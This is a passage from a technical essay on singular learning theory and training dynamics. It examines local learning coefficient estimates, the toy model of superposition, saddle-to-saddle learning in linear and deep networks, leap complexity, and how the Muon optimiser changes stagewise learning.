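The estimates also depend on the scale of the weights. In a network with ReLU activations, which pass positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero, multiplying one layer by ten and dividing the next by ten leaves the function unchanged. The exact LLC is also unchanged, as it is under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. But the spring and the noise act equally on all weights, so the rescaling changes the sampler's behaviour. Lau and colleagues obtained constant estimates over eight orders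 of magnitude of rescaling, but only after adjusting the sampler's steps by hand to compensate for the known rescaling factor.

### Plateaus and saddle points

The ordering claim is about the whole of training, but the LLC is defined only at a local minimum. Plateaus in training often lie near saddle points, where the loss still decreases in some directions.

The weak mode in the first section, where a pair of weights u and v has the loss ½(uv − 0.1)², shows what goes wrong. Before the network learns the mode, both weights are close to zero and the loss is on a plateau 0.005 above its minimum. An LLC at zero would be the exponent with which the volume of nearby weights whose loss is less than ε above the plateau shrinks as ε goes to zero. But half of all nearby weights, those with uv > 0, have a loss below the plateau, so the volume approaches half the neighbourhood instead of vanishing,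 and the exponent is zero. It would still be zero if the loss rose steeply in a thousand other directions.

The estimator still returns a number at the saddle. With 10,000 examples and γ = 1, a perfect sampler would move from the saddle to the lower-loss weights and return about −4.9. Keeping the sampler near the saddle would require γ above 109, more than ten times the largest value that Lau and colleagues recommend, and the estimate would still be negative. A short run might return a positive estimate, but only because the sampler had not yet reached the lower-loss weights.

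*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) applies the estimator throughout training, although it acknowledges that the definition covers only minima. It does so partly because Chen and colleagues had found the estimator reliable during training in a toy model. The resulting curves can show when the geometry changes, but they do not measure the λ in the free energy formula, whose derivation also assumes a minimum.

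One way around the problem is to replace the loss with a distance between the outputs of a network and those of the current network. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the volume of weights for which this distance is small. The current weights always minimise the distance, even on a plateau, so the method needs no spring. For the pair u and v at zero, the distance is proportional to u²v², which gives the cross again, with λ = ½. By this measure, learning the mode leaves the exponent λ at ½ and only changes the multiplicity, from two to one.

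### Other ways of counting dimensions

The simplest alternative is to count the directions in which the loss curves upwards. The eigenvalues of the Hessian give the curvature in each independent direction, and its rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. Chen and colleagues find that, at the simplest polygon solutions of their toy model, the LLC is half the number of directions that change the loss.

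Real networks have many eigenvalues that are small but not zero, so a measure by MacKay gives each eigenvalue a weight between 0 and 1. Muta and Imaizumi write it as the sum of h/(h + τ) over all eigenvalues h, where τ is a threshold. A direction adds close to 1 to the sum if its curvature is far above τ, and close to 0 if it is far below. On a quadratic loss, the SGLD estimator with its spring computes half this sum, with τ = γ/(nβ).

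Two further measures depend only on the function the network computes. In a linear network, this function is the product of the layers' matrices. The first measure is the product's rank, which is the number of modes it contains. The second is its description length, which is the number of bits needed to write it down. A 2×2 matrix takes four numbers to describe if its rank is two, but only three if its rank is one, because the fourth entry then follows from the others.

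The table shows these measures for the network with two 2×2 layers and the modes of strength 1 and 0.1. Each row uses the network's own output as the target, so the parameters in every row are at a minimum of the loss. The threshold τ is 0.5, large enough to make the differences visible.

| Weights | Rank of product | Numbers needed to describe product | MacKay's sum | Twice the LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
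| Both layers zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| First layer the identity, second zero | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Strong mode only | 1 | 3 | 2.1 | 4 |
| Both modes, layers equal | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Both modes, first layer ×10, second ÷10 | 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 4 |

An optimiser that stopped after learning the strong mode would have chosen a solution with lower rank and a shorter description than if it had also learned the weak mode, but its LLC would be no lower. This is partly because the network is so narrow. With ten units per layer, Aoyagi's formula gives LLCs of 37.5, 40 and 42 for products of rank zero, one and two, so each mode does raise the LLC.

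The first two rows matter for tie-breaking because both fit perfectly if the correct output is zero. A drift from the second row to the first would count as selection for low dimension when measured by the LLC or MacKay's sum. The rank and the description length of the product would not change, because the function is the same.

The last two rows have the same function and LLC, but MacKay's sum rises from 2.5 to 3.9. An optimiser that merely evened out the sizes of the layers would lower this sum, and so could appear to prefer simpler solutions.

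The same problem affects an experiment by Lau and colleagues that looks like good evidence for tie-breaking. They trained ResNet18, an image network, on CIFAR-10 with various SGD settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLC estimates, although the training loss reached zero in most runs. But the sampler ran for only 3,000 small steps. On a quadratic loss with 50,000 examples, a direction with curvature 1 would reach 94% of its full contribution in that time, while a direction with curvature 0.1 would reach only 24%. A flatter minimum would therefore give a lower estimate even if λ were the same.

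A low LLC does not guarantee a simple function, and the function with the lower LLC can have the longer description. In a one-weight model by Lau and colleagues, a random lookup table has λ = 1/16, while the identity function, which has a shorter description, has λ = ½. An optimiser that preferred the table would favour low effective dimension over a short description.

The figures in the table do not depend on the number of examples, but a direction that the data barely constrain at first may matter once there are more of them. *Learning Capacity* (Chen, Chang and Chaudhari, 2023) discusses a count of Hessian eigenvalues whose threshold falls roughly as 1/n. With a bell-curve prior of standard deviation one, a direction with curvature 0.0001 counts only once there are about 5,000 examples. The paper's own measure, learning capacity, is calculated from how quickly the test loss falls as the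 dataset grows, and on a quadratic loss it equals half the rank of the Hessian. Measuring it requires training 100 networks for each dataset size, and the result can be imprecise, such as 609 ± 560 for one network with 78,902 weights. The formula also assumes that the networks are samples from a posterior, whereas the main procedure uses networks from ordinary training, so it would be circular to use this measure to test whether SGD behaves like a posterior.

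## The toy model of superposition: comparing training with the posterior

The claim that SGD weighs fit against dimension as the posterior does comes largely from experiments on one small network. Chen and colleagues trained this network with SGD and sampled its posterior to check whether both processes pass through the same solutions. The network is small enough that they could calculate the loss of its main solutions exactly, and the LLC of some of them.

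### Six inputs in two dimensions

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the toy model of superposition in 2022 to study how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. The version here is an autoencoder that receives six numbers, compresses them to two, and tries to reconstruct all six. Its output is

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W is a 2×6 matrix and b is a list of six biases, which makes 18 weights in total. In each example, one of the six inputs has a random value between 0 and 1 and the other five are zero. The loss is the squared error, summed over the six outputs and averaged over examples.

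Each input has its own column of W, which is an arrow in the plane. If input i has the value μ, then output j is μ times the dot product of arrows i and j, plus the bias of output j, or zero if that sum is negative. Two inputs whose arrows are less than 90° apart therefore leak into each other's outputs unless a negative bias cancels the leak. A plane has room for at most four arrows that are all at least 90° apart.

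The simplest good solution is a square, with four arrows of length one at right angles and biases of zero. It reproduces four inputs perfectly and ignores the other two. Each ignored input is active in one in six examples and adds an average error of ⅓ in those examples, so the loss is 2/18, or about 0.111.

A pentagon represents five of the six inputs, with arrows of length 1.17 and biases of −0.28. Its loss is 0.0687, of which 0.0556 comes from the input it leaves out. A hexagon represents all six, with arrows of length 1.32 and biases of −0.62. An input of 1 comes out as 1.13 and adds 0.25 to each of the two neighbouring outputs, while inputs below 0.35 produce no output. Despite these errors, the hexagon's loss is lower, at 0.0482.

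These polygons come in several versions. For an input it ignores, the network can output a constant 1/12, the input's average value, instead of zero. This lowers the loss by 0.007. A square can also have silent corners, whose biases are so negative that their outputs are always zero. Chen and colleagues catalogued 18 families of such solutions and proved that the gradient is zero at each.

### Why the hexagon has the higher LLC

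At the hexagon, every weight affects the loss, but rotating all six arrows together does not change it. The loss rises quadratically in the other 17 of the 18 directions, so the LLC is 17/2 = 8.5.

At the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias are also free. As long as the bias is negative and the arrow is short, the sixth output stays at zero and the sixth input does not disturb the others. The arrow's two coordinates and the bias are three more free weights, which leaves 14 directions that are not free and an LLC of 7. The LLCs of the two solutions differ by 3/2, which is half the number of these extra free weights.

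If the pentagon outputs a constant for the sixth input, the three weights are no longer free, because the bias must be 1/12 and the arrow must have length zero. The LLC is therefore 8.5, the same as the hexagon's.

The LLC is harder to calculate for the squares, because the loss is not smooth there and its curvature depends on the direction of approach. Chen and colleagues had no exact LLCs for squares with six inputs, so they estimated them by sampling.

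| Solution | Loss | Exact LLC | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, one silent corner, two constant outputs | 0.1528 | unknown | 4.1 |
| Square, one constant output | 0.1042 | unknown | 5.8 |
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Pentagon, one constant output | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

The estimates are somewhat too high where an exact value exists, and they separate the last two solutions although these have the same LLC.

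### The posterior switches from pentagon to hexagon

The hexagon fits the data better but has a higher effective dimension than the pentagon, so the free energy formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon as the number of examples n grows. To test this, Chen and colleagues generated ten datasets at each of a range of values of n. They drew 3,000 samples per dataset from the posterior, using a standard Monte Carlo sampler and a normal prior with standard deviation one, and classified each sample by counting the polygon's corners and the positive biases. The hexagon replaced the pentagon as the most common solution between n = 600 and n = 700.

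The prediction was 601. Going from the pentagon to the hexagon lowers the loss by 0.02055, raises the LLC by 1.5 and raises the constant term in the free energy by 2.7535. The two free energies are equal when

0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.7535,

which gives n ≈ 601. The constant is the prior's penalty on large weights, which is 6.378 for the hexagon and 3.624 for the pentagon. Without it, the predicted switch would come at about 445.

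Such close agreement is partly luck. The calculation leaves out a constant that comes from the loss's curvature around each solution, and each unit of that constant moves the prediction by about 55 examples. The calculation also omits the ½ in Chen and colleagues' likelihood for an example, which is proportional to exp(−½ × squared error). Including the ½ would move the prediction to about 1,320, so the theory matches the experiment only if the sampler also left it out.

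The formula predicts where the switch happens more accurately than it predicts the odds further from the switch. At n = 1,000 it predicts about one pentagon with a constant output for every 52,000 hexagons, yet 3,000 samples for one dataset of that size included a few of these pentagons. Below n = 400, many samples are not close to any known solution, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading much into the results there.

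They repeated the experiment with fewer inputs. With five, the posterior switched from the square to the pentagon as predicted. With four, the square, which reconstructs every input perfectly, dominated the posterior at every sample size.

So the posterior of this network does prefer a worse-fitting solution of lower dimension when data are few.

### Plateaus in training

Chen and colleagues then trained the network by SGD in two sets of runs, both with datasets of 1,000 examples. In the first set, they started the weights at a square plus a little noise so that the runs would pass through high-loss solutions early on and show more transitions. They trained for 225,000 steps, or 4,500 passes through the data (epochs), with a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005.

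In the main example, the network began at a square with one silent corner and two constant outputs, moved to a square with one constant output, and ended at a pentagon. These are the first three rows of the table. The loss fell in two sudden drops with plateaus between them, and the estimated LLC rose sharply at each drop. An appendix covers 30 random seeds and shows all seven runs that had a transition. Three went from a square to a pentagon, and four moved between versions of the square.

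For the second set, they trained for 5,000 epochs from 400 starting points drawn from the posterior at n = 100. The plateaus again lay at the loss values of catalogued polygons. The longest sequence of transitions across both sets was the main example's sequence plus one more step, from the pentagon to the pentagon with a constant output.

The LLC estimator used the same settings throughout these runs. It returned negative values at the most degenerate squares, but Chen and colleagues report that it still ranked the solutions correctly.

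The observed transitions are good evidence for the ordering claim in this network, because every one lowered the loss and raised the estimated LLC. They are weaker evidence that SGD has any preference about dimension. Both sets of runs started at simple solutions with high loss, one by design and the other because the posterior at n = 100 favours such solutions, and the catalogued polygons with lower loss mostly have higher LLCs.

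### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues proposed a more specific link, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, whenever training moves from one solution to another, there is a Bayesian phase transition between the same two solutions. A Bayesian transition need not appear in training.

If we ignore the constant terms, the conditions for Bayesian transitions give two tests. Each drop in loss must come with a rise in LLC, and successive drops must be smaller per unit of LLC, provided that training goes through the transitions in the same order as the posterior.

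Both hold for the longest sequence seen in training. Its three steps reduce the loss by about 0.029, 0.018 and 0.005 per unit of LLC, using the estimates for the first two steps and the exact values for the third. With constants included, the corresponding switches in the posterior occur at about 190, 380 and 1,590 examples.

Chen and colleagues plotted the free energies for all the observed transitions and found a plausible Bayesian counterpart for most of them. Two transitions, both between squares with several silent corners, were inconclusive because the predicted switches occur at very small sample sizes.

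However, this test is weak because the hypothesis only requires that a switch exists at some sample size, which need not be related to the size of the training set. To first order, any step that lowers the loss and raises the LLC passes, so the test adds little to the ordering claim.

The hypothesis also doesn't require either solution to dominate the posterior. For example, the pentagon with a constant output becomes more probable than the plain pentagon at about 1,590 examples, but by then the hexagon is far more probable than either. The most probable solution therefore never changes from the plain pentagon to the pentagon with a constant output.

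The clearest Bayesian transition, from pentagon to hexagon, never appeared in training. This does not contradict the hypothesis, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the step may just be very improbable. For many pentagons, though, it looks impossible in training. If the sixth output is zero on every example and the sixth arrow is too short to affect the others, then the gradient for that arrow and its bias is exactly zero on every example. Noise from random batches cannot move them either, because it comes from differences between the examples' gradients. A posterior sampler can still move through the free directions until the sixth output becomes active.

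A run stuck in this way is not trading fit for dimension, and it would be just as stuck with a million examples.

### One dataset has one posterior

Bayesian phase transitions happen as n grows, but n was fixed at 1,000 in every training run. Each dataset has only one posterior, and at n = 1,000 it already favours the hexagon. The formula puts the odds against the pentagon at about 1,700 to one. Because the posterior does not change during training, a shift in which shape it favours cannot explain why the network moves from squares to pentagons.

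A fixed posterior could still pull the network towards more probable solutions. If SGD behaved like a slow sampler of the posterior at n = 1,000, it might start at an improbable square and pass through increasingly probable solutions on its way to the hexagon. The order of the steps would then depend on which solutions are easy to reach from one another, and the most probable solution would not have to change during training.

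At n = 1,000, the formula gives free energies of about 183, 146, 121 and 124 for the four solutions in the longest training sequence, and 113 for the hexagon. The first two steps lower the free energy, so they go towards more probable solutions, but they would also happen if SGD simply reduced the loss. In the step from the square to the pentagon, for example, the better fit lowers the free energy by 35, while the higher LLC raises it by only about 9.

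The last step is more informative because the two accounts disagree about it. Over 1,000 examples, adding the constant output to the pentagon improves the fit term by 6.9 but increases the dimension penalty by 10.4. The formula therefore favours the plain pentagon by about 30 to one in the posterior. The samples match this in direction, with plain pentagons more common than those with a constant output at n = 1,000. SGD nevertheless moved to the solution with the lower loss. A sampler would sometimes make this move too but would usually go back, whereas Chen and colleagues list no reverse transition for SGD.

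This is one kind of transition in one small network, and the formula's odds are rough. Still, it is the only one observed in which reducing the loss conflicts with following the posterior at n = 1,000, and SGD reduced the loss.

Another way to keep the Bayesian explanation is to let n stand for something that grows during training, such as the number of examples the optimiser has seen. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* does this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from its own attempts at a task. Each training step uses a new batch of attempts, so the dataset does grow. From this, the paper derives the qualitative prediction that performance should improve in sudden jumps, with the LLC rising at each one.

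The same reading does not fit the runs of Chen and colleagues. With 1,000 examples and a batch size of 20, SGD has gone through the whole dataset after 50 steps. On this reading, it would pass the switches at 190 and 380 examples within the first 20 steps and never reach the one at 1,590. But the plateaus were long enough to stand out in LLC estimates taken only once every 30 epochs, or 1,500 steps. Counting repeated examples as new ones would make n grow for longer, but a repeated example counts as new evidence in the posterior only if the dataset contains another copy of it.

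To test the trade-off claim in this network, one could compare SGD runs at n = 300, where the posterior prefers the pentagon to the hexagon, with runs at n = 1,000, where it prefers the hexagon. Chen and colleagues varied n for the posterior but not for SGD.

### Later experiments on the same model

Neubauer and Assis, in *toy models of superposition 2*, reproduced the original results and then varied the data across ten levels of sparsity, from one active input per example to several. At each level, they trained 200 networks starting from a hexagon and 200 from a randomly perturbed square. Lower loss again tended to go with higher estimated LLC, although they caution that only comparisons within one level of sparsity are meaningful.

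The inputs were either 0 or 1, which makes the hexagon a much better solution than in the original model. If the arrows have length √2 and the biases are −1, an active input comes out as exactly 1 and its neighbours as 0, so the hexagon has zero loss when each example has one active input. Yet networks that started near a square rarely reached it. Many had "dead" outputs that began with a short arrow and a large negative bias and never changed.

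A Bayesian trade-off cannot account for this. A network that ignores one of the six inputs has a loss of at least 5/36, which adds up to about 142 over the 1,024 training examples. A network with 18 weights has an LLC of at most 9, so the dimension term can favour the simpler solution by at most 9 log 1,024, or about 62. So the posterior would strongly prefer the hexagon, and the networks failed to find it because of where they started. Neubauer also reports that hexagons were more common in a few trial runs with a step size ten times larger. A preference that depended only on the amount of data would not change with the step size.

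Some runs started from a hexagon, a more complex shape. With moderately dense data, for which the best solutions are squares, some of these hexagons turned into squares as the loss fell. The number of corners is only a rough guide to the LLC, but these runs suggest that the steady growth from square to pentagon in the original experiments depended a good deal on the choice of starting point.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, asked whether free energy predicts how long transitions take, by analogy with the Arrhenius law in chemistry, which relates the rate of a reaction exponentially to the energy barrier that molecules must cross. Lakkapragada trained 60 toy models for 4,500 iterations each and compared the time between transitions with the change in free energy. The fitted line sloped upwards with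 one method of detecting transitions and downwards with another, and Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive. The test used the difference in free energy between the two sides of the barrier rather than the height of the barrier, which is what the Arrhenius law depends on. Lakkapragada names a way of estimating the barrier as the next step.

Neubauer and Assis used a batch size of 1,024, the same as the number of training examples, so each update used the exact gradient of the training loss. The networks still settled on distinct plateaus, and the ones with lower loss tended to have higher LLCs. This pattern can therefore arise without random batches, and so without batch noise that resembles sampling from a posterior.

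## Gradient descent without noise: why complexity rises in steps

Gradient flow, which has no noise, can also learn in steps. We can derive these steps by hand for a two-layer linear network.

### One mode at a time

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) analyse gradient flow on the squared error in this network. They assume the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so only the correlations between inputs and outputs matter. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix of these correlations into modes. Each mode links one direction in the input to one direction in the output, with strength s, its singular value.

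Suppose that each mode starts with its own direction among the hidden units, so the modes do not interfere. Two numbers then describe a mode: a weight a into the hidden layer and a weight b out of it. The network has learned the mode with strength u = ab, and the mode contributes ½(s − ab)² to the loss. Gradient flow gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ sets the unit of time. Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b makes the right-hand sides equal, so a² − b² never changes. Weights that start out equal therefore stay equal, and the product rule gives

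τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

which is the equation from the first section. If u starts at u₀, it reaches half its final value at

t = (τ/2s) log(s/u₀ − 1).

The table applies this to two modes with strengths 2 and 1, with τ = 1.

| Starting value u₀ | Strong mode half learned | Weak mode half learned | Gap between strong mode at 90% and weak mode at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.90 | 3.45 | none |
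| 0.000001 | 3.63 | 6.91 | 1.63 |

Both rows use the same data, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes the same time in each, 1.1 for the strong mode and 2.2 for the weak one. Only the waiting times change. The smaller start gives a clear plateau between the two rises, while the larger start gives hardly any, because the weak mode begins to rise before the strong one has finished.

While u is small, it grows roughly like e^(2st), so the strong mode pulls further ahead of the weak one the longer both stay small. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one has reached 4.3% of its final strength in the first row and 0.14% in the second. A smaller start thus brings the network closer to a solution that contains only the strong mode. That solution is a saddle point, as is every other point where the gradient is zero but the network could represent a better fit. Gradient flow slows down near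 these saddles but settles at one only from special starting points.

As in the first section's example, the ordering claim holds here but the trade-off claim does not. Gradient flow eventually learns even the chance correlations in a small dataset, which show up as extra weak modes.

Random starting weights separate the modes less neatly, so the modes compete for hidden units, which delays learning. In simulations with 32 hidden units and small random weights, Saxe and colleagues still found learning curves close to those the formula predicts. A tanh network behaved similarly, though they expect this to depend on the task.

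### The posterior of the same network

The posterior of a linear network also includes strong modes before weak ones, but for a different reason. In the earlier example with ten units per layer, the first mode raises λ by 2.5 (from 37.5 to 40) and the second by 2, regardless of their strengths. But learning a mode of strength s lowers the squared-error loss by s²/2, so stronger modes improve the fit more. If the output noise has a standard deviation of 10, the log-likelihood per example improves by 0.02 for the strong mode and 0.005 for the weak one. Ignoring constants, the posterior then adds the strong mode at about 840 examples and the weak one at about 3,230.

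The next table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time, assuming the averages in the dataset match their long-run values.

| Setting | Gradient flow: modes half learned at time | Posterior: modes added at sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths 2 and 1, u₀ = 0.001, noise 10 | 1.90 and 3.45 | 840 and 3,230 |
| u₀ reduced to 0.000001 | 3.63 and 6.91 | 840 and 3,230 |
| Noise doubled to 20 | 1.90 and 3.45 | 4,170 and 15,400 |
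| Both strengths halved | 3.45 and 6.21 | 4,170 and 15,400 |

The strengths affect both gradient flow and the posterior. The starting weights affect only gradient flow, while the noise level and the number of examples affect only the posterior.

Gradient flow and the posterior can even add modes in different orders. If the strong mode starts at 0.000001 and the weak one at 0.001, gradient flow learns the weak mode at time 3.45 and the strong one at 3.63, while the posterior's order stays the same. The posterior can also skip a step that gradient flow takes. When the weaker mode is more than about 90% as strong as the other, the one-mode solution does not dominate the posterior at any sample size, because the second mode adds less to λ than the first. Gradient flow still pauses at that solution if the starting weights are small enough.

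This comparison is only a heuristic. Each value of λ applies to a network whose correct output has that number of modes, so its weights are at a minimum. But the plateaus in training are at saddles, where the LLC is undefined and the free energy formula does not apply.

### Levine's opposing staircases

In September 2026, Levine posed the problem of turning this heuristic into a theorem, under the name "Opposing staircases". The first part is to find a quantity to play the role of the LLC at a saddle. The second is to compute it at each saddle of the deep linear network, and to prove or refute that it rises as the loss falls. Levine suggests the two-sided exponent as one candidate. Near a saddle, some weights have a loss within ε of the saddle's, either above or below. The exponent describes how fast the volume of these weights shrinks as ε goes to zero.

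A short calculation suggests that this candidate will not produce a staircase. Near a saddle, some weights have higher loss than the saddle and others lower, so a surface of equal loss runs between them. A layer of thickness proportional to ε around that surface meets the condition. The volume therefore shrinks no faster than ε, and the exponent is at most 1. In the network with ten units per layer and two modes, the exponent is 1 at both saddles and then jumps to 42 at the minimum. In a network with one unit per layer and one mode, it falls from 1 near zero, where the condition is roughly |ab| < ε/s, to ½ at the minimum, where the condition is ½(s − ab)² < ε.

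Another option is to treat the network's current output as the correct one, as the output-distance method in the section on measurement does. The values of λ used above then apply at the plateaus. For two layers of any width, Aoyagi's formula gives a λ that never decreases as modes are added. But this λ does not account for the better fits nearby, and no free energy formula connects it to the posterior at a saddle. Levine's problem requires such a connection, because the rising quantity should be the one that controls generalisation in the Bayesian theory.

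Levine proposes running the LLC estimator along a simulated staircase as a first check. The results would need careful interpretation, because the estimate can be negative at a saddle even with a perfect sampler.

### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Linear networks are a special case, but Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, find the same pattern in convolutional and attention-based networks. Their explanation starts by copying a narrow network into a wider one, either by adding a unit with zero weights or by duplicating a unit and splitting its outgoing weight between the two copies. The wider network computes the same function, and if the gradient was zero before, it still is. But small changes to the wider network's weights can usually improve the fit, so the best fit of a narrow network is typically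 a saddle of a wider one.

They also prove that a network can remain effectively narrow while it trains. Two units with identical weights have identical gradients, so they stay identical. In many architectures, a unit whose weights are all zero also stays at zero. If a small disturbance at a saddle brings one more unit into use, training can then approach the best fit with that number of units, which is the next saddle. Complexity here means the number of units a network effectively uses, which corresponds to rank in a linear network, the number of kinks in a ReLU network and the number of heads in an attention layer.

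These results allow a path from saddle to saddle, but they do not explain why training would follow it. Training follows such a path only if one part of the network grows much faster than the rest. In linear networks, the strongest mode grows fastest, and the weights of all units line up with it. In networks whose output is quadratic in the weights of each unit, a single unit outgrows the others. The simplest version of this growth is dv/dt = v². If two units start at 0.002 and 0.001, the first grows without limit as t approaches 500, when the second has only reached 0.002. In a real network the loss stops this growth, and the fastest-growing of the remaining units becomes large next.

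The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Adding units to a linear network had little effect on the plateaus, but adding heads to linear self-attention (attention without the softmax function) shortened them, because the largest starting weights lie closer together when there are more heads. Making all modes equally strong removed the later plateaus in the linear network but only shortened them in linear self-attention.

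The analysis of growth covers only two-layer networks and is partly heuristic. Networks with tanh activations first develop rank-one weights, as linear networks do, but nothing keeps the weights at rank one, so these networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. Large random starting weights generally remove the steps in any architecture, so a change in initialisation can add or remove the steps without any change in the data.

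### Waiting times in deeper networks

Depth makes the waiting time more sensitive to the starting weights. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, study the first plateau in networks of any depth with smooth activations. They let r of the layers, counted from the input, start at a small scale ε and the rest at a scale of one. The time to leave the first saddle is then proportional to

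- 1/Γ if r = 1,
- log(1/ε)/Γ if r = 2,
- ε^(−(r−2))/Γ if r is 3 or more,

where Γ is the length of the vector of correlations between the inputs and the target. With three small layers, starting from weights a thousand times smaller makes the wait about a thousand times longer. With four, it becomes about a million times longer. The total number of layers affects only the constant of proportionality.

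The proof uses an approximate version of the conserved quantity a² − b². In a smooth nonlinear network, the difference between the sizes of adjacent layers changes very slowly while the weights are small. The theorem assumes gradient flow on the squared error, a single output, and a nonzero Γ.

It also describes a case in which complexity does not rise one feature at a time. If the target is a sum of several nonlinear features, a network with a single output picks up all of them together as it leaves the first saddle, combined into a single direction in proportions fixed by the target and the inputs.

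ReLU activations are not smooth at zero and need a separate argument. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, look for the direction in weight space along which a network leaves the saddle at zero fastest. They prove that, in this direction, the weight matrices of the deeper layers have approximately rank one. In layer ℓ, the share of the squared singular values that does not belong to the largest one is at most

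8c ℓ^(−1/2) / (1 − c ℓ^(−1/2)),

where c depends on the data and on the escape speed. This is a weak guarantee at ordinary depths. The bound falls below 100% only when ℓ exceeds 81c², so if c is 1, it says nothing about the first 81 layers.

In practice the effect appears much earlier. In a six-layer network trained on handwritten digits from small weights, after the first saddle, one singular value dominated every layer, most clearly in layers four to six. A second appeared towards the end of training. The theorem covers only the escape from the first saddle, and the later steps are a conjecture.

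The fastest escape direction is not always the simplest. Bantzis and colleagues place eight points on a circle with alternating labels and train a three-layer network. The best escape direction with rank one in every layer has a speed of 0.414, but one with rank two in the first layer reaches 0.5. In their experiments, wider networks were more likely to find the faster direction. Gradient descent tended to take the faster direction here despite its higher rank, which suggests that its usual bias towards low rank arises because simple solutions usually grow faster.

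### Leaps

Some targets have no simple part that a network can learn first. For example, suppose each input consists of d random signs, +1 or −1, and the target is the product z₁z₂z₃z₄ of four of them. Knowing any one, two or three of these signs gives no information about the product, so a network has to discover all four at once. The target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ depends on the same four signs, but a network can learn it one sign at a time.

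Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difference by the "leap". When the terms of the target are ordered so that each adds as few new variables as possible, the leap is the largest number of new variables that any term adds. It is four for the single product and one for the sum. They conjecture that, apart from exceptional cases, SGD needs about d^(leap − 1) steps, or about d steps if the leap is one, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 signs, that is on the order of a million steps for the product and a hundred for the sum, even though the sum is the longer formula.

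They illustrate this with a target whose terms contain 1, 5, 9 and 14 of 100 signs. The test error fell in four drops separated by plateaus, whose lengths roughly matched the leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. Their theorem is narrower than the conjecture. It covers Gaussian inputs, a two-layer network with smooth activations, and targets in which each term contains the previous one. It also requires that the first layer be trained before the second and that a projection keep the weights bounded.

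This version of SGD draws a new example at every step, so it is noisy, and its number of steps can be compared directly with the number of examples Bayesian inference needs. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four signs out of 100. A Bayesian who knows that the target is a product of four signs could identify it from little more than 22 noiseless examples, since each one rules out about half of the remaining candidates. Bayesian inference over a network's weights would need more examples, but no search. SGD's million steps reflect the difficulty of finding the solution, which the free energy formula does not include.

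With the same kind of target, complexity may also fall during training. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, prove that an idealised learner with imprecise gradients may need a richer internal representation to learn a product of k signs than to compute it. A few units can compute the product, however many signs the input contains, but to learn it with fixed gradient precision, the learner must start with a representation whose effective width scales at least as d^(k−2). By this measure, which differs from the LLC, complexity can start high and fall as the network learns the product.

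### Changing the optimiser

If the steps come from differences in growth rates, an optimiser that removes those differences should remove the steps. Muon comes close to removing them. It makes the nonzero singular values of each weight matrix's update approximately equal, so a weak mode gets about as large an update as a strong one.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares Muon with gradient descent. Its theory covers Spectral GD, a simplified version of Muon that has no momentum and makes the update's singular values exactly equal. In the two-layer linear network, a and b then both grow at a rate of one until their product, u, reaches s. If they start near zero, u = t², so a mode is complete at t = √s. The mode of strength 1 is complete at t = 1 and the mode of strength 2 at t = 1.41, so the weaker mode now finishes first. Reducing u₀ from 0.001 to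 0.000001 delays both by only 0.03.

There are no plateaus either. Both modes are active from the start and remain active while the loss falls to zero. If we count active modes, the ordering claim therefore fails for Spectral GD, although it holds for gradient flow in the same network. Dragutinović and colleagues prove a similar result for linear attention, where gradient flow learns one head at a time and the spectral version learns all heads together.

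The optimiser can also affect which of several perfect fits training finds. In one experiment, a linear network had seven input sources and seven output sources, each with its own layer, and a shared layer in between. The task was always the same mapping from four numbers to four vectors, but each input source encoded the numbers differently. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of input and output sources. SGD and Spectral GD both fitted these pairings perfectly. With SGD, the shared layer had a rank of about four, which is all the task requires, and the network was also correct on the other pairings. With Spectral GD, the shared layer had a much higher effective rank, and the network failed on the other pairings.

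This supports the tie-breaking claim for SGD, at least with rank as the measure of dimension, and counts against it for optimisers in general. A small transformer trained with full Muon showed a similar weakness when learning to count in a circle with different step lengths. After training on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, the network trained with SGD handled the unseen step of −2 almost as well as a step of 2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly. These are small tasks designed to have a shared structure, and Dragutinović and colleagues leave open what happens in large models.

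In another of their experiments, each image contained a handwritten digit and a single bright pixel whose position also identified the label. SGD relied on the digit for longer than Muon did, and its best accuracy on digits without the pixel was higher. When the pixel was bright enough, Muon's was higher. So SGD favoured the more dominant feature in the data, which need not be the one that generalises.

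A posterior depends on the model, the prior and the data, but not on the optimiser, so it cannot by itself explain why gradient descent learns in steps and Muon does not. A Bayesian account of the steps also has to include something specific to gradient descent.

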